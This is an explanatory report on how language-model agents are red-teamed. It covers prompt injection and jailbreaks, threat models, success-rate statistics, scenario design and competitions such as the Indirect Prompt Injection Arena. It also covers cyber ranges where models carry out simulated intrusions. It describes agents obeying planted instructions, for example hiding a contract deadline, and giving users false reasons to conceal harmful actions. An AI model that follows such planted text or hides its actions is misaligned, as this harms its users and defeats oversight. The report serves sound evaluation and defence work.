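# Scenario-based security testing of language models and the attackers who adapt to it

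## How language models are attacked and how their security is tested

Security testing of a language model means attacking it in a controlled setting to find out what a real attacker could make it do. A language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Companies now connect these programs to mailboxes, web browsers and code editors, so a bad output can lead to a harmful action.

A user might ask an email assistant to summarize the morning's unread messages. The software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the messages into a single text and passes it to the model. Among the ordinary lines of one message, a stranger has included an instruction to forward certain mail to an outside address. If the model then outputs a command to forward that mail, the software carries it out, and the user may see only the summary. The US National Institute of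 Standards and Technology includes this case in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

An assistant of this sort is an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. The model produces output, the software turns that output into an action, and the result is added to the text the model receives. This loop repeats until the task is done, and any pass through it can bring in text that a stranger wrote.

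A *prompt injection* is an instruction that a third party plants in material a model reads. It can work because, as NIST explains, data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels. Any label that tells them apart is also text. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command.

In a *jailbreak*, the model's own user tries to make it break its rules, for instance to get instructions that the developer has told it to withhold. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attacker works against. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. This matters in practice because one remedy that NIST lists for attacks by users is to ban the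 offending account, which in the email case would punish the victim. The terms are not used consistently, though. NIST calls the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection and also has a "direct" kind, in which the user's own text overrides the developer's instructions. Nasr and colleagues use "prompt injection" only for the outsider's attack.

### Three roles for a model

In the email case the model is the target of the attack. A model can also be the attacker's tool, either against people, for example by writing a fraudulent letter, or against computer systems, by finding and exploiting flaws in software. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, note that real attackers already use AI to help with parts of a cyberattack or to automate them. People use the phrase "AI red teaming" both for tests of a model as a target and for tests that use a model as a weapon,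 which causes confusion. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a review of AI as a weapon, also notes that the term covers two perspectives. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed AI-enabled cyber offence and defence separately from attacks on machine learning itself.

Each role needs its own test. Testers measure how a model fares as a target by attacking a working copy of the assistant and counting how often the harmful outcome occurs. To measure how useful it is for attacking people, they send some participants messages written by the model and others messages written by a person, then compare results such as clicks or payments. Counting how often the model agrees to write the messages does not measure this, since it may agree every time and write messages that fool nobody. To measure how useful it is for attacking computer systems,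 testers give it access to a closed network or a program with known flaws and record how far it gets, or how much faster a human attacker works with its help.

A good result in one test is weak evidence about the others, because a model that ignores planted instructions may still write a convincing fraudulent letter for a user who asks for one. A model can also start as the target of an attack and then become its tool. NIST describes an injected email that makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. It also cites a demonstration in which injected instructions led a chatbot to persuade its user to reveal their name, which the chatbot then leaked. A test that stops at the first wrong output would miss the effects of such attacks on users and their contacts.

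### Red teaming

*Red teaming* means testing a system by acting as its attacker, and the name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. Computer security soon had a similar practice. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), Karger and Schell, two US Air Force officers, reported attacking Multics, a time-sharing operating system, between March 1972 and June 1973. The Air Force was considering it for a data centre with both Secret and Top Secret material. Majumdar and colleagues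 start their history of red teaming in computing about a decade later, with the National Security Agency's red teams of the 1980s. The difference is partly one of terminology, since Karger and Schell called their work a penetration exercise. The term "red teaming" reached a wide AI audience after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

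In a penetration test, experts look for holes in a computer system, while a red team models a particular adversary and examines the system from that adversary's position. The attack may not involve the AI. Someone who wants a victim's mail could plant an instruction for the AI, but could also steal a password or exploit a bug in the mail program. Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it is an AI component, and show that testers rarely do the same. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional computer-security red teams. None of the conventional papers noted a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the scanning or software-exploitation stages that make up much of a conventional attack.

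Some researchers object that AI systems differ fundamentally from ordinary software, so borrowing the routines of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that even if the systems differ, attackers do not distinguish between AI problems and software problems. This seems right for a deployed assistant with a mailbox and a login page, but the argument is weaker for a model on its own, which has neither.

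### Threat models

To play an attacker, testers must first specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, which together make up a *threat model*. For the email assistant, the goal might be to get a copy of every password-reset message. The attacker knows which product the victim uses but not the developer's instructions to it, can only send the victim mail, and will send at most two hundred messages. Changing any of these changes the test. For example, an attacker who can also open an account with the same product can practice in private, so the two-hundred-message limit no longer caps the number of attempts.

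NIST provides terms for describing an attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The goals are disrupting a service, making a system misperform, breaching privacy and enabling misuse. Access can mean sending the model queries, altering documents or web pages it will read, controlling some of its training data, or controlling the model itself. A jailbreak needs query access, and a prompt injection needs control of something the model will read. Knowledge ranges from a full view of the model's internals ("white-box") to almost none ("black-box"). Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the scores the model assigns to possible next words and those who see only the finished text.

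It is harder to settle how large a budget the attacker should have. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much it costs to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day offers no security in the strict sense. NIST worries that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find. The cost of an attack would still matter to someone choosing an assistant for a small firm, because a defence that forces the attacker to rent hardware for a day per victim might end mass fraud but do nothing against a spy.

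### Attack success rate

The usual result of such a test is an *attack success rate*, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If testers send 50 planted emails to an assistant and 2 of them work, the rate is 4%. But testers want to know the chance that the next attack of this kind will work, and 50 attempts give only a rough estimate of it. The table gives invented counts with 95% intervals, calculated by the standard exact (Clopper–Pearson) method. Each interval is the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well.

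| Successes | Attempts | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 4% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 5 | 50 | 10% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 4% | 2.9% to 5.4% |

If two assistants were equally secure and seven attacks succeeded in total, chance alone would split them at least as unevenly as 2 and 5 about 44% of the time. A vendor whose assistant let 2 attacks through therefore has little basis for advertising it as more than twice as safe as a rival that let 5 through. Even 0 successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of 7%. These calculations assume independent attempts, and fifty rewordings of one trick provide less information than fifty different tricks.

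More attempts reduce this kind of error, but they don't fix a mismatch between the things measured, which is the main concern of *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which the threat model and the definition of success together determine. Two tests with different threat models estimate different probabilities, so comparing their success rates is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

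An attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, an attacker who can send one email succeeds 1% of the time, while one who can send two hundred succeeds about 87% of the time against the same assistant. Chouldechova and colleagues found published research that compared success rates based on different numbers of attempts. One team reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, but it had scored its own method on the best of 392 answers to each request and the older method on a single answer. With 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

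They then tried simple repetition on Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta. They sent the model 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, with its randomness turned up, and counted a request as a success if any answer complied. By that measure, 83% of the requests succeeded. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two studies used different automatic judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the success credited to a jailbreak's design can come from repetition.

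A single set of attacks can yield several valid success rates, depending on how successes are counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models across 44 simulated deployments. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded. The rate was 12.7% when counted by user session, and 100% when counted by whether each model ever produced each forbidden behaviour. The session rate was 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 27.1% for attacks planted in outside data. The organisers also added one model late and warned that this might have inflated its rate.

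Scoring can also mislead, because testers often leave the verdict on each attack to an automatic judge, which may itself be a language model, and judges miss some real successes and flag some harmless answers. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is α times the share of real successes the judge catches, plus (1 − α) times the share of failures it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60% and the system looks less secure than the first, though the two are equally secure. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask testers to report the judge's errors separately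 for each system and each method of attack.

An attack reported without a success rate can still be useful. As they concede, a red team often wants only to show that a failure is possible, and one example is enough for that. The contest's organisers add that a low rate is not reassuring when a single success can compromise a whole system. But anyone choosing between two assistants, or deciding whether a new defence has helped, needs success rates, reported with the number of tries and the rest of the threat model.

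Testers also have to say whether the attacker could learn during the test. A static test uses attacks that someone fixed before seeing the defence, often ones that worked on earlier models. An adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence, see what fails and change method until the budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences this way.

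## What a test scenario is and what makes a set of them systematic

A *scenario* is a test that fixes the setting in which attacks are attempted. It specifies five things: the deployment (the software and the tools it can use), the user's task, an attacker with a threat model, a harmful outcome, and a rule for scoring whether that outcome occurred. Testers don't fix the attacker's words, so hundreds of people can attack the same scenario in thousands of ways.

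A prompt list does the reverse, fixing the attacker's words and little else. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four major collections, including AdvBench, which consists of 500 adversarial strings. Sending these strings to a model shows which ones it complies with, but not what happens to a person whose assistant encounters hostile text halfway through a job, because the list doesn't describe a person or a job.

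A benchmark question has a right answer, and no attacker is trying to make the model get it wrong. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is a common measure of what a model knows but a poor guide to its security. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public attack competition described below, the correlation between models' GPQA scores and the success rates of attacks against them was −0.31 (p = 0.30), too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

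In an open-ended red-team exercise, people attack a system and decide as they go what harms to look for. This is a good way to find harms nobody had thought of, but it doesn't give a usable attack success rate, because nobody has defined an attempt or a success and the attackers may not spread their effort widely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviewed six exercises on commercial and research models and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there.

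### One scenario from start to finish

Suppose the owner of a small catering firm uses an email assistant that can list, open and summarize her messages and mark them as read. Each morning she asks it to summarize her unread mail and list anything due that week. On the morning of the test she has twelve unread messages, including one from a client with a contract that she must sign by Friday.

The attacker is a rival caterer who wants her to miss the deadline. He knows which assistant she uses and that the client has sent the contract. He cannot see her mailbox or the developer's instructions, and he can send her at most five messages. The harmful outcome is that the assistant follows his instruction to mark the client's message as read and leave it out of the summary. A test that checked only for stolen money or leaked data would record a pass, because neither occurs.

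The testers write the scoring rule before anyone attacks. Their first draft counts an attack as successful if the client's message is flagged "read" when the run ends. They try the rule on a harmless mailbox, with an ordinary newsletter in place of the rival's message, and it still counts a success, because the mail program flags every message the assistant opens. They rewrite the rule so that a success requires the assistant to have issued a separate command to mark the message as read, which the log will show, and the summary to omit both the deadline and the planted instruction. The newsletter run now correctly scores as a failure.

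Some published tests contain mistakes like the first draft's. *CT0* (2026), a report on a language model for cybersecurity, reused scenarios from the Arena with their original checkers. In one, which involves a fake FedEx approval, the checker reported a match for both models tested even after neutral text had replaced the attack.

In each attempt, the software loads the mailbox and passes the owner's request to the model, which opens the messages one by one, including the one with the rival's text. The testers record every command and the final summary, then reset the mailbox and let the attacker try a different wording. The counts below are invented.

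| Marked the message as read on command | Left the deadline out of the summary | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | Success |
| Yes | No | 6 | Failure |
| No | Yes | 1 | Failure |
| No | No | 89 | Failure |

The assistant obeyed the rival in 10% of attempts, but the attack's success rate is 4% because in six of those attempts the owner still saw the deadline and could sign. The 10% measures how often the assistant takes orders from strangers, and the 4% measures how often the owner loses the contract as a result. In the one remaining case, the assistant missed the deadline on its own, which hurts the owner just as much but is an ordinary error.

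The assistant may still have behaved unsafely in the 96 runs where the attack failed. In one of them it might have sent the rival a list of her clients, which this rule would not have detected. *GreyZone* (2026), a set of ten test applications for agents, notes that an unsuccessful attack in its own tests means only that the test did not verify the targeted violation under the conditions used.

### Four conditions for a systematic set

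One scenario covers one harm to one user. A set of scenarios is *systematic* if the testers draw them from a stated space of deployments and harms, state the threat model, fix the scoring rule in advance, and report failures as well as successes.

When testers state the space their scenarios are meant to cover, a reader can see what they left out. If they list four deployments and five kinds of harm, a reader can check how many of the twenty combinations have a scenario. Security engineers sometimes build such a list from an attack tree, a diagram of the routes to an attacker's goal. Without a list, testers tend to report the number of attacks that worked, which is a poor measure of coverage. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute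 of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. At worst, the attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and on 11 of 40 against the other copy.

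Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because simple attacks already worked on them. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried. They say this is at least partly because a tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so thousands of successes may come from a handful of techniques.

Changing the threat model can change how models rank. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 commercial models, first with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase and escalate. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.4 looked safer than Claude only in the single-message test. The rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Cisco,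 which sells security products, calls these attacks prompt injections, but most of the techniques it describes are ones a model's own user would use, which makes them closer to jailbreaks.

Fixing the scoring rule in advance stops testers from choosing between 4% and 10% after they see the catering results. Unless testers also report failed attacks, readers can't tell whether the attackers needed five tries or five thousand.

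### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan, the company that ran the 2025 contest with 22 models, held the first round of the Arena in the last quarter of that year. Every attack was what NIST calls "indirect", meaning that it was planted in material the model read. Of the Arena's 41 scenarios, 18 involved using tools such as email, 15 involved working on code, and 8 involved operating a computer through its screen. A participant chose a scenario and one of 13 models, whose names the organisers hid, and wrote the planted text. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

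An attack in the Arena succeeded only if it passed two judges. The tool judge, an ordinary program, checks whether the target model took the harmful action, for example by comparing the command it issued with the one the scenario names. The prompt judge is a language model. It receives a description of the scenario, one to three criteria and the conversation with the attacker's text removed, and it scores the target's last turn from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Typical criteria are that the reply to the user shows no sign that the target encountered a planted instruction, and that it gives a false but convincing reason for the action. A success therefore usually means that the target did harm and that a user reading its reply would not have found out.

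Requiring both conditions changes the comparison between models considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the prompt judge, for a final rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest, had a final rate of 0.5%, and only 23.7% of its harmful actions passed the prompt judge. Dividing 0.5% by 23.7% suggests that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 17 times as vulnerable by the Arena's rule, and about 8 times by the action alone. The order is the same either way, but the second comparison is more relevant to a buyer who cares about deleted files whether or not the user hears of it.

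All 13 models failed at least once. Attacks succeeded most often in tool-use scenarios (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). The organisers suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they were based on real transcripts of coding agents, which resemble the models' safety training data. If so, the higher rates elsewhere partly reflect how artificial those scenarios were. Attackers eventually broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios included in the results (four pilot scenarios were excluded) and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

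For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. No curve flattened out, so there was no sign that attackers were using up a limited stock of weaknesses. For a few models, the curve became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, probably because people found a method that worked widely and began to reuse it. In one group of 63 almost identical attacks, the same template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so the 8,648 successes include many near-duplicates. Because the curves combine results from hundreds of people and dozens of scenarios, they don't show how likely one determined person is to succeed against one target.

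#### Why the rates do not carry over to real use

The organisers call their threat model more permissive than real conditions. Participants could see the whole conversation, including the user's request, and knew which action they had to trigger, while the rival caterer would know neither. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters they ran around their models, and by default tested the models without the step-by-step reasoning that many products use. They therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on what a single planted text can do.

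"Upper bound" is too strong, because the rates also depend on how good the attackers were. OpenAI later rebuilt the Arena to test GPT-Red, a model that it trains to attack other models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that it had not trained on. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives 13% for human red-teamers. These are OpenAI's own results, and they cannot be compared with the Arena's rates because they count scenarios broken rather than successful attempts. Still, they suggest that human contestants left many weaknesses in GPT-5.1 unfound. The Arena also gave each attack one chance to work, so participants could not plant several texts that build on each other, as some real attackers could.

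Participants chose their own targets, so effort was uneven across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 about 12,000. GPT-5.1 was added only for the last wave, and three models were not tested on the computer-use scenarios because they could not process images. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity. A rate per attempt corrects for the number of attempts but not their quality. The count of scenarios broken corrects for neither, and Opus 4.5 received roughly 320 attempts per scenario, compared with 530 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

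The organisers answer that the ranking of the models stayed largely stable throughout, and that the weaker models had not attracted more participants. This supports the ranking more than the individual rates, which the organisers warn against reading as measures of security in deployment. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and commented on its design. Participants could not see the models' names, which removes one way Anthropic's involvement could have affected the results, and the US and UK government institutes commented on the scoring.

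The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. With the failed attacks left out, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45%, up from 8.5% in the competition, and two models that had done better than it in the competition did worse, at 51% and 53%. Both sets of rates are correct, but the second covers only attacks that had already beaten some model. The rerun also showed how well attacks transfer between models, which the competition could not. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presents this asymmetry as a main finding.

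Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the model where they had first worked. Each attack ran once per model in the competition, so some of the recorded successes and failures were partly luck.

### The forerunner and the later rounds

The 2025 contest, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, differed from the Arena in what it let attackers do and what it counted.

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Arena, first round |
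|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Route of attack | typed into the chat or planted | planted only |
| What counted | breaking a stated policy | a harmful action, usually also hidden from the user |
| Who decided | automatic judge, with human experts on appeal | a program and a language model |

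The two overall rates are nearly equal, but this means very little because the tests behind them differ in every respect that Chouldechova and colleagues list as a reason not to compare. The Challenge covered a wider range of harms than the Arena, with four kinds in all: leaking confidential information, adopting a goal that overrides the safety rules, producing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions. A success could be a forbidden answer in a chat window. The Challenge also had a looser threat model, because the attacker was sometimes the user and sometimes an outsider.

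The Challenge's organisers, too, turned its successful attacks into a benchmark, which has 4,700 attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that one attack per scenario broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and that ten per scenario broke nearly all of them for most models. The Challenge's reporting was less complete, because Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at their developers' request when it first published the rates for each model. Buyers could compare those seven models' failure rates with the others' but could not tell which products they were.

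The Arena has since run regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty for planted-text attacks on complete commercial agents, including their surrounding software, and calls it the largest and most realistic exercise of its kind so far. Reflection co-sponsors the bounty, so this description is partly self-promotion. But attacking the complete product does address a gap in the first round, which switched off the vendors' filters. In October 2026 Gray Swan's *Latest News* listed a challenge with $300,000 in prizes, compared with $171,800 in 2025.

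Successful attacks from the Arena also feed a benchmark that developers cite. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a secondary account, describes a version with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, with duplicates removed. When the attacker had 15 tries, Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) opened a public tracker that includes a test of this type. The company says that it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, while it also does private work for AI laboratories. Because a benchmark of saved attacks is static, a low failure rate shows that a model resists attacks people have already found. A new round is needed to test whether they can find others.

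### Two criticisms

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argues that people use the term "red teaming" so loosely that presenting it as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a display of protection that protects little. The six exercises it examined differed in purpose, in who carried out the attacks and in how much they published. Many had a threat model that specified only "harmful" behaviour. No standard told the companies what to disclose, and they shared examples of their findings in only half of the cases. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying what kinds of flaw it should find or how testers should report them. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had red-teamed a model while disclosing little about what it had tested or found.

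The paper proposes a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. They include which version of the model is being tested, which threat model applies, what counts as success, whether the testers' resources match a real adversary's, who will see the report and who must fix the problems. Researchers at Scale AI, which evaluates models for other companies, make a similar proposal. They want testers to check a product against its own safety specification, with realistic attackers, and to include the tools, users and monitoring around the model. Their reason is that no useful shared definition of "harmful" exists, since an answer that is dangerous from a medical adviser may be fine from a writing tool.

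Systematic scenarios meet much of this criticism. In the Arena, it is clear who attacks, what they know, what counts as success and how many attempts failed. But the design leaves open one question on the list, how much risk is acceptable. It doesn't establish whether a rate of 0.5% is good enough to let an assistant handle a firm's mail, or what a developer must do at 8.5%. The organisers gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models, but the laboratory decides what to do with them. Without a threshold, a careful test can still end up as theatre, because the company can quote the rate and release the product anyway. Cisco has proposed one such threshold, under which a person should review any model whose success rate differs by more than 15 percentage points between single messages and conversations. Eight of the 15 models it tested would have needed that review. The 15-point threshold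 is arbitrary, but a developer who adopts it before testing at least has a standard that its model can fail.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets and concluded that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Datasets are mostly in English and come mostly from institutions in richer countries, so tests may miss harms to other people. Risk can also build up over several exchanges, which a list of single prompts will miss. The researchers recommend focusing evaluation on the context of use, involving subject experts in defining harm, and examining whole interactions.

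A scenario can include this because it has to specify a deployment and a task, and some scenarios also specify the user. In one scenario from the 2025 Challenge, the assistant is a shopping agent whose instructions state that its user is 14 years old, and the attacker tries to make it buy a gun. The same purchase might be legal for an adult, so the harm comes from the user's age. In the catering example, marking a message as read matters only because the owner has a contract to sign, and the same command on a newsletter would do her no harm.

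But filling in the user's details doesn't tell testers who the actual users are. Competition organisers write the user's request themselves, so everyone who attacks the scenario meets the same imaginary person. A deaf user who relies entirely on written summaries, or a user whose mail is in two languages, appears only if one of the organisers thinks of them. Testers could vary the user while holding the attack fixed, for example by running the deadline scenario for an owner who reads every message herself and for one who reads only the summary. That multiplies the number of runs, and testers would still need to ask the firm's staff how they use the assistant. If testers state the space of deployments and harms they consider, critics can at least point out which users are missing.

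## Operational realism and what it costs

*Operational realism* is how closely a test matches actual use on five dimensions: environment, task, attacker, defender and consequences. Testers can learn different things from two equally complete scenarios because one resembles the setting where people will use the system and the other does not. The invented catering test from the previous section is more realistic on some dimensions than on others.

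| Dimension | In the catering test | In the owner's working life |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Twelve unread messages in a copy of the mail program | Years of mail, with long threads, attachments and newsletters |
| Task | One request for a summary | The same request, among many others that day |
| Attacker | A tester playing the rival, with five messages to send | A rival who may know her habits, or a fraudster with thousands of other targets |
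| Defender | The model alone | A spam filter, and a client who phones when the contract doesn't arrive |
| Consequences | The testers reset the mailbox | She loses the contract, and the rival risks getting caught |

These gaps bias results in different directions. Leaving out the spam filter probably makes the assistant look easier to attack than it is, while a tester who gives up after an afternoon makes it look harder. Testers therefore can't correct for poor realism by lowering the measured rate by a fixed percentage. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was also only partly realistic, with hundreds of motivated attackers but no vendors' filters for them to get past.

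### Attacks on live banks

Banks already run security tests that score high on nearly every dimension. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a framework for them, TIBER-EU, in 2018 and now lists twenty countries that have adopted it. EU law also requires financial institutions that regulators select to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a site that covers financial regulation.

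The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how such a test works. A specialist firm first studies the bank and the groups likely to attack it, then writes scenarios based on those groups' methods. A red team carries out the scenarios against the bank's live systems, which can include deceptive emails, phone calls and in-person visits. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion. This lets the testers see whether anyone notices the attack and how they respond, which an ordinary penetration test of a single system does not show.

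Such a test uses the real environment and the real defender. The red team closely imitates an attacker but, unlike a criminal gang, has to obey the law and avoid doing damage. The framework warns that a test could crash a critical system or expose customers' data, so it sets strict requirements for who may carry one out. The consequences are partly real too, since an accident would hurt the bank even though a successful simulated theft would not.

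This realism makes the results hard to compare. The ECB says that a test produces an account of the institution's strengths and weaknesses, not a pass or a fail. Each test is also built around one institution, so nobody could use the results to rank two banks the way the Arena ranked 13 models. Because of the cost, one test every three years is normal under the framework. A company that sells an AI assistant may replace the underlying model several times in that time.

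### Building attacks from real incidents

Letting a new AI model attack a working bank would be reckless, so testers usually build a simulated company instead. *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark of this type from Irregular, a company that evaluates the cyber abilities of AI models. The model acts as the attacker's tool, and the benchmark tests how far it can carry an intrusion.

Irregular starts from real incidents. Its staff work out what the attackers decided at each point and what limited their choices, then turn this into an attack tree that lists what must be true before the attacker can take each step. They then build a new simulated organisation, with its own network, websites and staff, where the same kind of attack is possible. A model exposed to accounts of the original incident therefore can't simply repeat the original attack.

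The benchmark tests models at three levels. A *task* is a single skill, such as adjusting a piece of code. A *path* is one branch of the attack tree, followed through several steps. A *campaign* is the whole attack, with several possible routes, dead ends and incomplete information. Irregular argues that the upper levels are needed because a model can do well on every task and still fail to put them together. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model completes each one 95% of the time, independently. It will complete the whole attack 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%, so two models that look nearly the same on single tasks can differ greatly over a whole attack. Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly, because an attacker can retry a failed step and an early mistake can make later steps harder. Testers need the campaign level to find out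 how much these effects matter.

Campaigns also include simulated employees, whose caution varies with their role and who respond when the model tries to deceive them. Irregular says their decisions reflect research on how people behave, but it reports no comparison with real staff. If the simulated employees are more trusting than real ones, the benchmark will overstate what a model can do. Experiments with real people could test this.

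Irregular calls its description a working draft and lists several limits. The simulation can't reproduce everything about a working company, including its defenders and staff. The tools for tracking how small errors build up over a long attack are still crude. The benchmark doesn't fully cover attacks in which several models work together, or show how much the results depend on a model's settings. Irregular also wants to use the benchmark to learn how much a model would help an unskilled attacker, but it can provide only indirect evidence, because a direct measurement would need unskilled people working with and without the model.

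### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its simulated networks *cyber ranges*. One of them, The Last Ones, is a company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from scouting to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in from outside.

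AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. The table combines those results with AISI's December tests on Zero Energy, a harder range.

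| Model | Range | Runs solved | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | December 2026 |
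| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

None of the three ranges had live defenders. The Last Ones had no defensive software either, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI was still listing the same gaps in July.

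Zero Energy closed some of them. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Its computers ran software that automatically blocks suspicious activity, but no person or AI system was watching the network and responding. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, so an alert security team would have had a long time to notice them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

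Zero Energy also has no planted way in, whereas The Last Ones has a known chain of weaknesses for the model to find. This makes Zero Energy more realistic, since a real network may not have a way in, but it makes a failure harder to interpret. When a model fails The Last Ones, testers know that it missed something that was there. If only GPT-5.6 Sol had tried Zero Energy, AISI could not have told whether the model was too weak or the network had no way in. AISI learned that there was a way in only when the two newer models succeeded.

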